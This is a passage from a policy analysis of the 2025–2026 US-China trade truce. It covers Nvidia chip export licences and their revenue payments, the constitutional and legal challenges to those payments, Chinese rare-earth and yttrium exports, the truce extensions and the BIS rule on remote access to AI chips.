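Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped shipping or whether it would start again. The Chinese import limits are the simplest explanation, because Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy also attributed the low sales to Beijing's refusal to authorise imports.

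Political pressure in Washington may have contributed. BIS had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips the day before Kress spoke, and a House committee had voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Nvidia's new chairman, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company's board had also set up a national security committee.

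The administration did not publicly ask for the halt. After the House released the licence records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's chip exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

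## Whether the US government may charge for export licences

The Trump administration asked for a payment on both Nvidia chips it cleared for China, seeking 15 per cent of revenue from the H20 in August 2025 and 25 per cent on the H200 in December. Both demands face a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences. The H20 arrangement was an informal understanding with Nvidia. For the H200, the administration sent the chips through the United States and taxed them as imports.

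### The 15 per cent on the H20

Trump first wanted 20 per cent, and credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading him to accept less, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). White House officials confirmed that the deal also covered AMD's comparable chip. The newspaper reported that, without the restriction, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, and would have owed the government $1.1 billion of that under the deal.

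Very little of this was in writing. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details in mid-August. On 27 August Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it. In a statement quoted by Capital Brief (2025), the company also warned that "any request for a percentage of the revenue" could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. Nvidia carefully described the payment as something officials expected, which left it room to dispute the demand later.

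It is unclear whether Nvidia ever paid the 15 per cent. Its H20 sales under the August licences came to about $60 million, so it could have owed at most $9 million. Nvidia's quarterly report of August 2026 describes those licences but doesn't mention the 15 per cent.

### How the 25 per cent became an import tariff

After Trump announced the H200 sales, heise online's *AI Chips for China* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government would have to collect its share as an import duty to get around the ban on export taxes. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, therefore had to enter the United States first, and the laboratory tests in the January 2026 licensing rule provided a reason to bring them in.

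Trump signed the tariff on 14 January, the day before the licensing rule took effect. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs.

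The proclamation puts a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips but exempts most domestic uses: data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public agencies, consumer products and civilian industry. The Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. The duty therefore applies to an H200 bound for Shenzhen but not to one bound for a data centre in Texas. The White House fact sheet named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the chips affected, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

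### One shipment from Taiwan to China

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 1,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each, or $25 million in total.

| Stage | What happens | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, which needs a BIS licence for the sale | – |
| US customs | Nvidia imports the chips and declares their value | $6.25 million in duty |
| US laboratory | An independent laboratory tests a sample from the batch | The cost of testing |
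| Export from the US | Nvidia ships the chips under its licence | No refund of the duty |
| Chinese customs | Officials admit the chips if the buyer has a Chinese import licence | $25 million from the buyer to Nvidia |

Nvidia would have $18.75 million left after the duty. Its gross margin across all products was 75 per cent in the quarter to July 2026. If the H200 had the same margin, the chips would have cost $6.25 million to make, leaving Nvidia a gross profit of $12.5 million. The duty would reduce its gross profit by a third, but the sale would still be well worth making.

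The calculation assumes that Nvidia declares the full sale price at customs. Trump described the government's share as 25 per cent "of the chips in terms of the dollar value", but the duty depends on the chips' value when they enter the United States. If Nvidia declared $20,000 a chip, it would owe $5 million, or 20 per cent of what the customer pays.

Importers can often recover duty on goods they later re-export, which is known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, and Mondaq advises companies importing chips for re-export to China to plan for the duty as well as the licence conditions. The proclamation also covers foreign-trade zones, where companies can store or process foreign goods before paying duty. Chips entering a zone keep the tariff treatment they had on arrival, but the duty is due only when they enter the country "for consumption". A company might argue that it owes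 no duty on chips exported straight from a zone. Nvidia seems not to rely on this argument, since it tells investors that any H200 shipped under the licences is subject to the tariff.

The government has probably collected far more from the H200 than from the H20. Nvidia's Chinese sales of this generation of chips were less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so the tariff on them was at most about $220 million. The tariff on the following quarter's $2.4 billion of sales would be about $600 million if the customs values matched the sale prices. Nvidia said in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

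### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". It binds Congress as well as the president, so if the payments are export taxes, Congress could not legalise them by passing a law.

The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. In *Thames & Mersey* (1915), it struck down a stamp tax on insurance policies for export shipments because insuring a voyage was an integral part of exporting. It followed the same approach in *United States v. IBM* (1996), which also concerned export insurance. Future Perfect, a Vox newsletter, applied that ruling to the 15 per cent deal and noted that lawyers including Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, had raised the constitutional problem as soon as Trump announced the deal.

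The government may still charge exporters for a service. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Court accepted that the clause permits such user fees but struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, a poor measure of how much an exporter used the port. The 15 per cent arrangement looks very unlike a user fee, because the government would collect a hundred times more money on $100 million of chips than on $1 million, even though BIS would not do a hundred times more work to license them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the arrangement likely unconstitutional.

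The best defence of the H20 payment is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship them from there, so they are never "exported from any State". Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, concedes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks both schemes are illegal.

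That defence doesn't work for the H200, because routing the chips through the United States gives the government an import to tax but also makes them exports from American soil. The government has to argue instead that the duty is a tax on importing. The duty's legal form supports this, since customs collects the money on arrival under a published proclamation. Dong replies that the Court looks at how a tax operates in practice, and that this one falls on chips because they are going to China. Her argument is strong, because an importer can avoid the duty by keeping the same chip in an American data centre.

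### Licence fees and Congress's power to tax

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Dong reads this as covering a share of the sales a licence permits. The government could answer that Congress meant to ban only application charges, not a payment due months later on actual sales. This answer is weak if officials would have refused the licence without the payment. Trump said that if he was going to allow H20 sales, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something".

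For the H200, the government can also argue that customs collects an ordinary duty and BIS charges nothing. Dong calls this separation only formal, because Nvidia cannot use the licence without first importing the chips and paying the duty.

Even without the fee ban, the administration would need Congress's permission to raise the money, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court interpreted a law on agency fees as allowing agencies to recover the cost of specific services, but not to raise general revenue. The 15 per cent deal had no published legal basis. The 25 per cent duty relies on Section 232, but Dong argues that it doesn't serve that law's purpose. The proclamation describes US dependence on foreign chips as a problem, yet it exempts almost every chip Americans import for their own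 use and taxes those that are only passing through the country.

A precedent supports the government. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allowed the president to charge licence fees on imported oil, so the law covers charges as well as quotas. The proclamation also presents the duty as the first step towards broader chip tariffs. Its wording is a little wider than Dong suggests, since the duty would apparently also apply to chips imported for re-export to other countries, unless the Commerce Secretary exempted them. But the oil in *Algonquin* was for American consumption, and charging for it could plausibly reduce dependence on foreign oil, whereas a tax on chips that go on to China does little to reduce American dependence on chips from Taiwan.

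### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Export Control Reform Act also blocks most ordinary challenges to BIS decisions. Dong argues that courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency broke a clear and specific prohibition, such as the ban on fees. She writes that the plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not point to such a prohibition.

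Nvidia and AMD are the most obviously injured because they bear the cost, but they also have the least reason to sue, since they want the licences and need the administration's goodwill to get future ones.

Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Rival chipmakers such as Huawei could lose Chinese customers to Nvidia, as could American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese developers that would get the chips. American buyers might wait longer or pay more for their own orders if Nvidia made more H200s for China. They would all have to show that the government issued the licences because of the payments. Otherwise a court could strike down the charge and leave the licences, and the competition, in place. Their injuries were also fairly small while Beijing kept most of the chips out, and it became harder to argue that those injuries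 were imminent after Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

Chinese customers would have a simpler complaint if the tariff raised their prices, but Nvidia says it has not passed the cost on to them. Dong thinks they would be unlikely to sue even if it had.

States that tax Nvidia's profits are more promising plaintiffs. Most tax a share of a company's income equal to the state's share of its sales. California, for example, taxes corporate profits at 8.84 per cent. If a $600 million duty reduced Nvidia's taxable income by the same amount, and 10 per cent of its sales were in California, the state would lose about $5.3 million. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but even a much smaller loss could be enough for standing. The government would reply that California gains, because Nvidia earns more from taxed sales to China than from no sales. A state would therefore want to show that the government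 would have allowed the sales without the payment, which is the opposite of what a competitor has to prove.

The Cato Institute thought in 2025 that a legal challenge might not come soon, and in late January 2026 Dong was still urging someone to bring one. Trump's proclamation is the fullest official statement of the legal basis. It cites Section 232 but does not address the Export Clause or the ban on licence fees.

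### A financial interest in approval

The policy objection would remain even if the courts upheld both charges. BIS requires a licence because a chip may be dangerous in the wrong hands. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce that danger, but it gives the government a reason to approve the sale. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, warned that the 15 per cent deal could be bad for both national security and the economy.

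Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied any conflict, arguing that these particular chips raised no national security concerns, according to Fortune (2025). If so, the government was going to allow the sales anyway, and the charge gave the public a share of profits that would otherwise have all gone to Nvidia. Two facts give this view some support. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that officials had assured it of H20 licences, about a month before the 15 per cent deal became public, and Nvidia's shareholders have borne the cost so far.

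If the H20 posed no security problem, as Bessent argued, BIS had no good security reason to keep requiring a licence for it, and the licence became mainly a way to collect money. But officials had told Nvidia in April that they were worried about Chinese supercomputers. Trump's own explanation suggests that the payment was a condition of his approval.

The revenue is probably too small to matter much to the federal budget. At $25,000 a chip, the duty on all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would be about $5.5 billion, or roughly 0.1 per cent of a year's federal revenue. But a president can show the public a payment much more easily than a risk avoided, and officials who want to refuse a licence now have to justify giving up government income as well as exports. Bessent called the H20 deal a "beta test" and said the government could extend it to other industries. Each extension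 would give officials a financial reason to keep a licence requirement they no longer needed, or to approve a sale they would otherwise have refused.

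## Whether the truce was kept, November 2025 to December 2026

Both governments kept the suspensions they had published after Busan, and in November 2026 they extended them to January 2027. The promises that only the White House announced are harder to check, especially that China would issue general licences and keep exporting rare earths. China did issue licences, and its magnet exports reached a record, but the United States received fewer magnets than in previous years.

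### The first general licences

MOFCOM confirmed on 4 December 2025, five weeks after the summit, that it was issuing general licences. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, did not say how many exporters had one or which products they covered, according to Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*. Trivium expected the main Chinese exporters and their largest non-military customers to benefit first.

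A general licence lasts a year and sets a volume for each customer, according to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026), a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert. These licences reportedly go to exporters whose buyers have a record of past purchases, so they help large magnet makers and their regular clients. Smaller producers have to apply as before.

Licences issued in early December 2025 would expire about a year later, while the two governments are bargaining over whether to extend the truce again. Slow renewals would put the most pressure on American buyers then.

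Other buyers also found licences easier to get, though approval was still not guaranteed. European Union officials told reporters that China was approving about 75 per cent of applications, up from 50 per cent in October. The European Association of Automotive Suppliers still complained of unpredictable decisions throughout the second half of 2025, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026).

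### Record magnet exports, but fewer to the United States

After the summit, China's rare earth exports rose 26.5 per cent from October to November 2025, to 5,493.9 tonnes, according to Reuters' *China’s rare earth exports jump in November after Xi-Trump meeting* (2025). The table shows magnet shipments and draws on The Standard's *Chinas rare earth magnet exports hit second highest ever in Nov*, Reuters' *China’s rare earth exports rise, shipments to US fall* (2026), Evenett's briefing and MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

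| Period | China's magnet exports to all countries | To the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,150 tonnes, up 12 per cent on October | 582 tonnes |
| January and February 2026 | 10,763 tonnes, up 8.2 per cent on a year earlier | Down 22.5 per cent on a year earlier |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | 33,200 tonnes, about a quarter above the norm | 9 per cent below the norm |
| August 2026 | – | 512 tonnes, down 13 per cent on a year earlier |

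The "norm" is Evenett's average for the same six months in the four previous years. China exported more magnets worldwide than in any of those years, but fewer to the United States. The European Union received its largest shipments in four years, and Japan received 50 per cent more than its average. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the same pattern for the first half of 2026, with magnets flowing freely to most countries but "throttled to the US".

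Evenett suggests that the shortfall may be China's delayed punishment of the United States for starting the trade war. But he warns that customs data, which record only what China shipped, don't show how much American buyers asked for. American importers also paid extra tariffs on Chinese goods for at least part of the period, which gave them a reason to buy less.

The United States received less unprocessed lanthanum metal than its average and no unprocessed neodymium or cerium metal, although none of the three is on China's April 2025 control list. MOFCOM's licensing therefore can't explain the whole decline. American companies make few magnets and so buy little of these metals anyway, and there had been earlier periods with no neodymium or cerium shipments.

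The August figures also fit a general slowdown at least as well as they fit punishment of the United States. Exports to the United States fell by 13 per cent from a year earlier, less than exports to Japan (17 per cent) or Germany (22 per cent). The research firm Capital Economics thought China was slowing its licence approvals and said it "appears willing to test the limits of the truce", but if so, Germany was affected more than the United States.

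Direct shipments also understate how many Chinese magnets Americans use. The United States imported 451,575 electric vehicles in 2025, more than half of them from Mexico, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths*. At one motor per car and one to two kilograms of magnet per motor, those vehicles contained roughly 450 to 900 tonnes of magnets, about as much as China ships directly to the United States in one or two months. Most of these magnets probably came from China, but Chinese customs recorded them as exports to wherever the motors were made.

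The latest trade figures, for October 2026, cover rare earths rather than magnets and give no breakdown by country. October exports were worth $82.24 million, 45 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). But the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026) reported that the volume exported from January to October was 8.7 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025. Foreign buyers seem to have paid more per tonne, either because prices rose or because they bought more of the expensive elements.

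### The yttrium shortage

The clearest American shortage was of yttrium. Manufacturers use it in the coatings that protect jet engines from heat, and the United States imports all of its supply. The Center on Global Energy Policy found that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to the United States fell by about 75 per cent in 2025. Aerospace organisations were still warning of shortages in February 2026, more than three months after the Busan meeting.

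Evenett writes that the United States received "not a single kilogramme of yttrium" in the six months after the summit, but his data cover only the metal, not oxides or other compounds. The Center, which counted oxide, found that shipments began to recover in March. Yttrium carbonate, from which producers make the oxide, had not recovered by April. Smith (2026), in *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector*, reports that yttrium exports rose again in July.

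The yttrium shortage is better evidence against China than the magnet figures. Yttrium has been on the control list since April 2025, supplies fell very steeply, and engine makers cannot easily do without it. China also sent the European Union more yttrium metal than usual over the same winter. The shortage still does not prove that China broke a promise, because MOFCOM never publicly promised any quantity, and the White House text committed China only to issuing licences.

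The United States has no quick replacement. The Center considers Serra Verde's Pela Ema deposit in Brazil the most credible new source, and expects yttrium to make up 42 per cent of its full output. But the mine produces a mixed concentrate, and the company has not yet decided to build a plant to separate it.

### Military customers and Japan

China never agreed to supply the American armed forces, and its ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force throughout the truce. Under the December 2024 notice that contains the ban, anyone in any country who passes restricted Chinese goods to an American organisation also faces legal liability, according to the text published by the regional news site 广西新闻网 in *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026).

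This creates a problem for companies such as Boeing and Honeywell, which sell to both airlines and armed forces. In December 2025 Trivium China did not know whether general licences would cover them. If MOFCOM counts such a company as a military user, it can refuse yttrium for a civilian engine and still say it is keeping the truce. Such refusals may have caused some of the aerospace shortage, but MOFCOM does not publish them.

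Japan's experience weakens Bessent's claim that the deal had protected every country. China suspended its October controls worldwide, but in February 2026 it blacklisted twenty Japanese companies over dual-use concerns, following remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Japan's total magnet imports from China were well above average up to April, so the restrictions did not cut it off. But they showed that Beijing could still use its older licensing powers against an American ally during the truce.

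### What Washington held back

The United States kept its main promise on export controls by leaving the Affiliates Rule suspended. It also delayed chip tariffs that it could have imposed in December 2025, although the published Busan terms did not mention them. Officials had already finished the inquiry on which the tariffs were based, so the delay is fairly good evidence of restraint.

It is usually harder to document what a government refrained from doing than what it did, because officials who quietly drop a planned rule publish no notice, and they may have dropped it for reasons other than the truce. Trivium reported that both governments had lifted sanctions and paused trade investigations in the first month after Busan, steps that were visible because they undid measures already announced.

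The United States still took some measures against Chinese technology companies during the truce. In 2026 the Pentagon added leading Chinese firms to its list of alleged military companies, and in November BIS issued a major new rule on AI computing. The administration seems to have judged each measure separately rather than freezing all of them.

### The Beijing summit and the listings of June 2026

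Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House fact sheet said China would address American concerns about shortages of "yttrium, scandium, neodymium, and indium" and about Chinese restrictions on selling equipment and technology for processing rare earths. S&P Global noted that MOFCOM's summary, published a day earlier, did not mention rare earths.

As after Busan, only the American account contained the promise on minerals. The promise to "address" concerns set no quantity or deadline, and it was weaker than the White House's earlier claim that general licences meant the "de facto removal" of China's controls. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, read the wording as a sign that China would keep its licensing system. He also found the list of elements "curious" because it included neodymium, which China had never put under the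 April controls, and he knew of no shortage of it elsewhere.

Five weeks later China took its most serious step against American companies since Busan. On 22 June it put ten of them on its export control list and barred 46 from selling to the Chinese government. The ten included MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, and USA Rare Earth, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). The listing stops exports of dual-use goods from China to the ten companies and prohibits anyone abroad from passing on such goods of Chinese origin to them.

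China was retaliating for the Pentagon's decision to label leading Chinese technology firms as linked to China's military. As in October 2025, the commerce ministry presented the measure both as retaliation and as a security control. Its spokesperson cited "malicious actions" by the US government as well as national security and non-proliferation.

The procurement ban closely matched the Pentagon's list, but the export ban went further, since the list does not block exports. China also chose its targets well. The United States is counting on companies such as MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to reduce its dependence on China. Cutting them off from Chinese equipment could delay the new supply that would weaken China's bargaining position, even if it does not affect the magnets carmakers buy now. The export ban is also hard to reconcile with the May promise to address concerns about processing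 equipment.

Neither action clearly broke the published terms of the truce. The United States had not promised to keep the Pentagon's list unchanged, and China had promised to lift old retaliatory measures but not to avoid new ones. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, said the listings showed "how fragile the bilateral truce is". But the truce held. Yttrium exports to the United States rose the following month, and Xi's visit to Washington went ahead in September.

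### The Washington summit and the two-month extensions

The September summit led to an extension of the truce but no known change to either country's controls on chips or minerals. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York beforehand, agreed to start a dialogue on AI and discussed extending the truce. Bessent announced that month that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, a much shorter extension than the yearly renewals Trump had expected.

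Both governments issued the legal notices extending their suspensions only when the old ones were about to expire. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule in early November, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls on 9 November, in a short statement that gave no reasons.

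MOFCOM renewed a third suspension on 24 November. It covers the clause of the December 2024 notice that contains the near-ban on gallium and similar materials and the stricter checks on who buys Chinese graphite and what they use it for, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

MOFCOM's notice, reproduced in Chinese by 新华网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), suspends the clause from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Press reports disagreed about how long this renewal would last. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) first says the suspension would continue "through 2027", which would mean more than a year, but later gives the correct end date of 27 January.

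| Suspended measure | Original end of the suspension | New end |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's near-ban on selling gallium and similar materials to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The three expiry dates still differ because the original notices set different dates and each extension added about two months. The difference probably has no strategic meaning, but if the truce collapsed on 10 January, China's near-ban on gallium would stay suspended for another 17 days unless MOFCOM ended the suspension early.

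The shorter period makes the truce less useful to companies, because a manufacturer can't build a magnet plant in two months and may not even be able to approve a new supplier. The shorter period does help negotiators, who can threaten to let a suspension lapse in January instead of waiting until the following autumn.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

Export controls on AI chips were written mainly to stop shipments, so a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in a Malaysian or Brazilian data centre and use it over the internet.

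BIS tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It filed the rule on 16 November 2026 and brought it into force on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

#### How the threshold works

The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It applies worldwide and also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore office.

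"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores 15,832, so a data centre could provide Chinese customers with 757 of them without exceeding that threshold. That is few by the standards of large AI developers. By May, BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 H200s and similar chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries, about 200 times as many.

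A company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between linked sites. Suppose an operator has two sites in Brazil, each with 400 H200s for Chinese customers. Each site scores about 6.3 million, well below the limit. If the operator runs them as a single network that shares work, BIS adds the scores together. The total is about 12.7 million, so the supplier needs a licence. The same applies if the operator bought the chips for local customers and later uses them for Chinese customers.

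Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether such past arrangements were legal could be challenged.

#### Five more countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them to China. Customers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if they meet the conditions and the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

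Another part of the rule covers factories that make chips for other companies. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The rule removes some ways of showing that a chip is not restricted, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. This may be why South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers halted some shipments to Chinese buyers, as The News International reported.

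BIS relaxed some controls at the same time. It formally repealed most of the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published in January 2025, including its controls on AI model weights. The Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, so the repeal changed little in practice.

### The timing of the rule and China's response

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Before the London talks in 2025, American officials had tried to time the Affiliates Rule to avoid such a clash, but in November 2026 they published a wide-ranging control three days before the summit, with less than two months of the truce left.

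The timing was probably deliberate. According to BIS, two other bodies ordered the rule and drafted it: the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White House. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the chief American negotiator with China. In May 2025, by contrast, the Commerce Department imposed some of its restrictions without telling other agencies. The people responsible for the truce knew about the November rule and evidently thought that the truce could survive it, or that they would benefit from having it in place before the January deadline.

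The rule is therefore evidence against the view that the truce had frozen American controls on AI. It is unclear whether BIS meant it as denial or leverage. The rule closes a real gap and applies to companies in many countries that have no part in the talks, and both facts suggest denial. But existing data centres have 90 days before the rule affects them, and that period ends five weeks after the truce does. Until then, negotiators could still offer China generous licences or a delay.

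China's first response was verbal. On 17 November a commerce ministry spokesperson expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*), and the foreign ministry threatened countermeasures. Two days later the leaders were friendly in public and Trump asked for more farm purchases, but the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

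MOFCOM renewed the gallium suspension five days after the summit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China is not known to have taken any countermeasure against the rule by early December 2026.

China reacted much more mildly than in October 2025, when MOFCOM announced its broadest controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule. This may be because the new rule mostly burdens data centres outside China, while Beijing was already limiting its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips. China may also be saving its response for the negotiations over January. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said the main question was what conditions would extend the ceasefire, and thought the two leaders might bargain up to the deadline. They are due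 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

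## What was exchanged in each case

The truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the two governments will soon have to decide again what to offer each other. The table compares the four main exchanges so far. A "new" measure is one that a government introduced after the tariff escalation began in April 2025.

| Exchange | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave | New or older measures? | Reversible? | Delivered? |
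|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | An end to restrictions on chip-design software, ethane and jet engines | Faster decisions on rare-earth licences | Both new | Yes: BIS can send new letters, and MOFCOM can slow approvals | US: yes. China: largely, as magnet exports recovered by July |
| H20, July 2025 | Licences to sell the chip | Nothing it confirmed; Lutnick said magnets | US: new, but an extension of older chip limits | Yes, for future shipments | Licences yes, but only about $60 million of sales |
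| Busan, October 2025 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule and port fees; a tariff cut of 10 points | Suspension of its October controls and its near-ban on gallium; general licences and soybean purchases, according to the White House | Mostly new, but the US fentanyl tariff and China's gallium near-ban were older | Yes: the main suspensions expire in January 2027 | Suspensions yes, licences partly, soybeans on course for 2026 |
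| H200, December 2025 | Case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial | Nothing known | US: older | Yes, for future shipments | Licences for 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, but limited sales before Nvidia stopped shipping |

### New measures and older ones

The London deal returned the United States to its earlier position, but not China, which kept its April licensing rules.

The Busan deal was more even, because each government suspended the main export controls it had imposed that autumn. Washington also halved its earlier fentanyl tariff, and Beijing gave up its 2024 near-ban on gallium and similar materials.

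The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Trump and Xi Turn Back the Clock* judges that Xi won his concessions "without giving up anything meaningful in return". It relies on the leaders' first statements and does not mention gallium. Its judgement fits rare earths better than gallium, because most of the rare earth controls China suspended had not yet taken effect.

The H200 decision is the only one of the four in which the United States loosened an export control that predated the dispute. The H20 is harder to classify because its licence requirement was three months old but closed a gap in the earlier limits.

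Since January 2025, China has set up a working licensing system for rare earths, and the United States has loosened its policy on the H200. In the United States' favor, China has suspended its near-ban on gallium, and BIS has tightened its rules on remote access to chips. China has gained more on export controls overall, mainly because none of the exchanges removed its April 2025 rules.

### What each government could take back

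China can reverse almost all its concessions without passing a new rule. The main exceptions are the March 2025 blacklistings that MOFCOM ended outright. The two chip decisions can't be used to test this pattern, because China acknowledged giving nothing in return.

The United States also kept the option of enforcing its Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the rule again without repealing it. Both sides have largely learned to "hold on to any and all sources of leverage", as CSIS warned after the London talks that they might.

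How easily each side can reverse its concession depends more on the goods than on the legal form. A carmaker uses up its magnets and soon needs more, so MOFCOM can restore the pressure by refusing new shipments. A data centre can use an H200 for years, so if BIS stopped licensing the chip, Chinese companies could still use those they already had.

### Concessions without a stated return

Both governments described the London and Busan agreements as exchanges, and each concession that China confirmed came with an American one. China is not known to have conceded anything in return for the H200 decision, and it never confirmed Lutnick's account that the H20 was traded for magnets.

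The United States may also have made an unannounced concession. At a briefing on the Beijing summit in May 2026, published as CFR's *Media Briefing*, Chris McGuire said the administration had not made the usual yearly updates to its controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment since taking office. He thought this freeze greatly benefited Beijing, which kept its own licensing rules in force. Officials may have had other reasons for not updating the controls, and the BIS rule on remote access has since ended the freeze on chip controls.

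### What arrived

Each government acted quickly when it only had to publish or withdraw a notice. Delivery was much less reliable when the goods also needed Chinese approval, as both the H200s and the rare earths did.

Estimates of the American shortfall vary widely. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reports a moderate shortfall in magnets. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) cites a much larger estimate by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS, which probably covers metals and compounds rather than finished magnets.

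| Source | Goods | Period | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenett | Magnets | November 2025 to April 2026 | 9 per cent below the average for those months in the four previous years |
| Semafor | Magnets | 2026, as reported in July | 20 per cent below the 2022–2024 average |
| Evenett | Mixed and alloyed rare-earth metals | November 2025 to April 2026 | 60 per cent below the average for those months in the four previous years |
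| Newsroom America | Rare earths | One year after Busan | Nearly 75 per cent below the level before the restrictions |

China's partial delivery may be deliberate. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned not to keep a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, AsiaOne, 2026). The same article reports that, apart from soybeans, China has made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised. Shen was describing a general approach, so his remark does not prove that officials held back any particular rare-earth licence.

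### Who had the stronger hand?

The main argument for China's advantage is that a magnet shortage disrupts production quickly. Some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets in 2025, and Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, according to Evenett.

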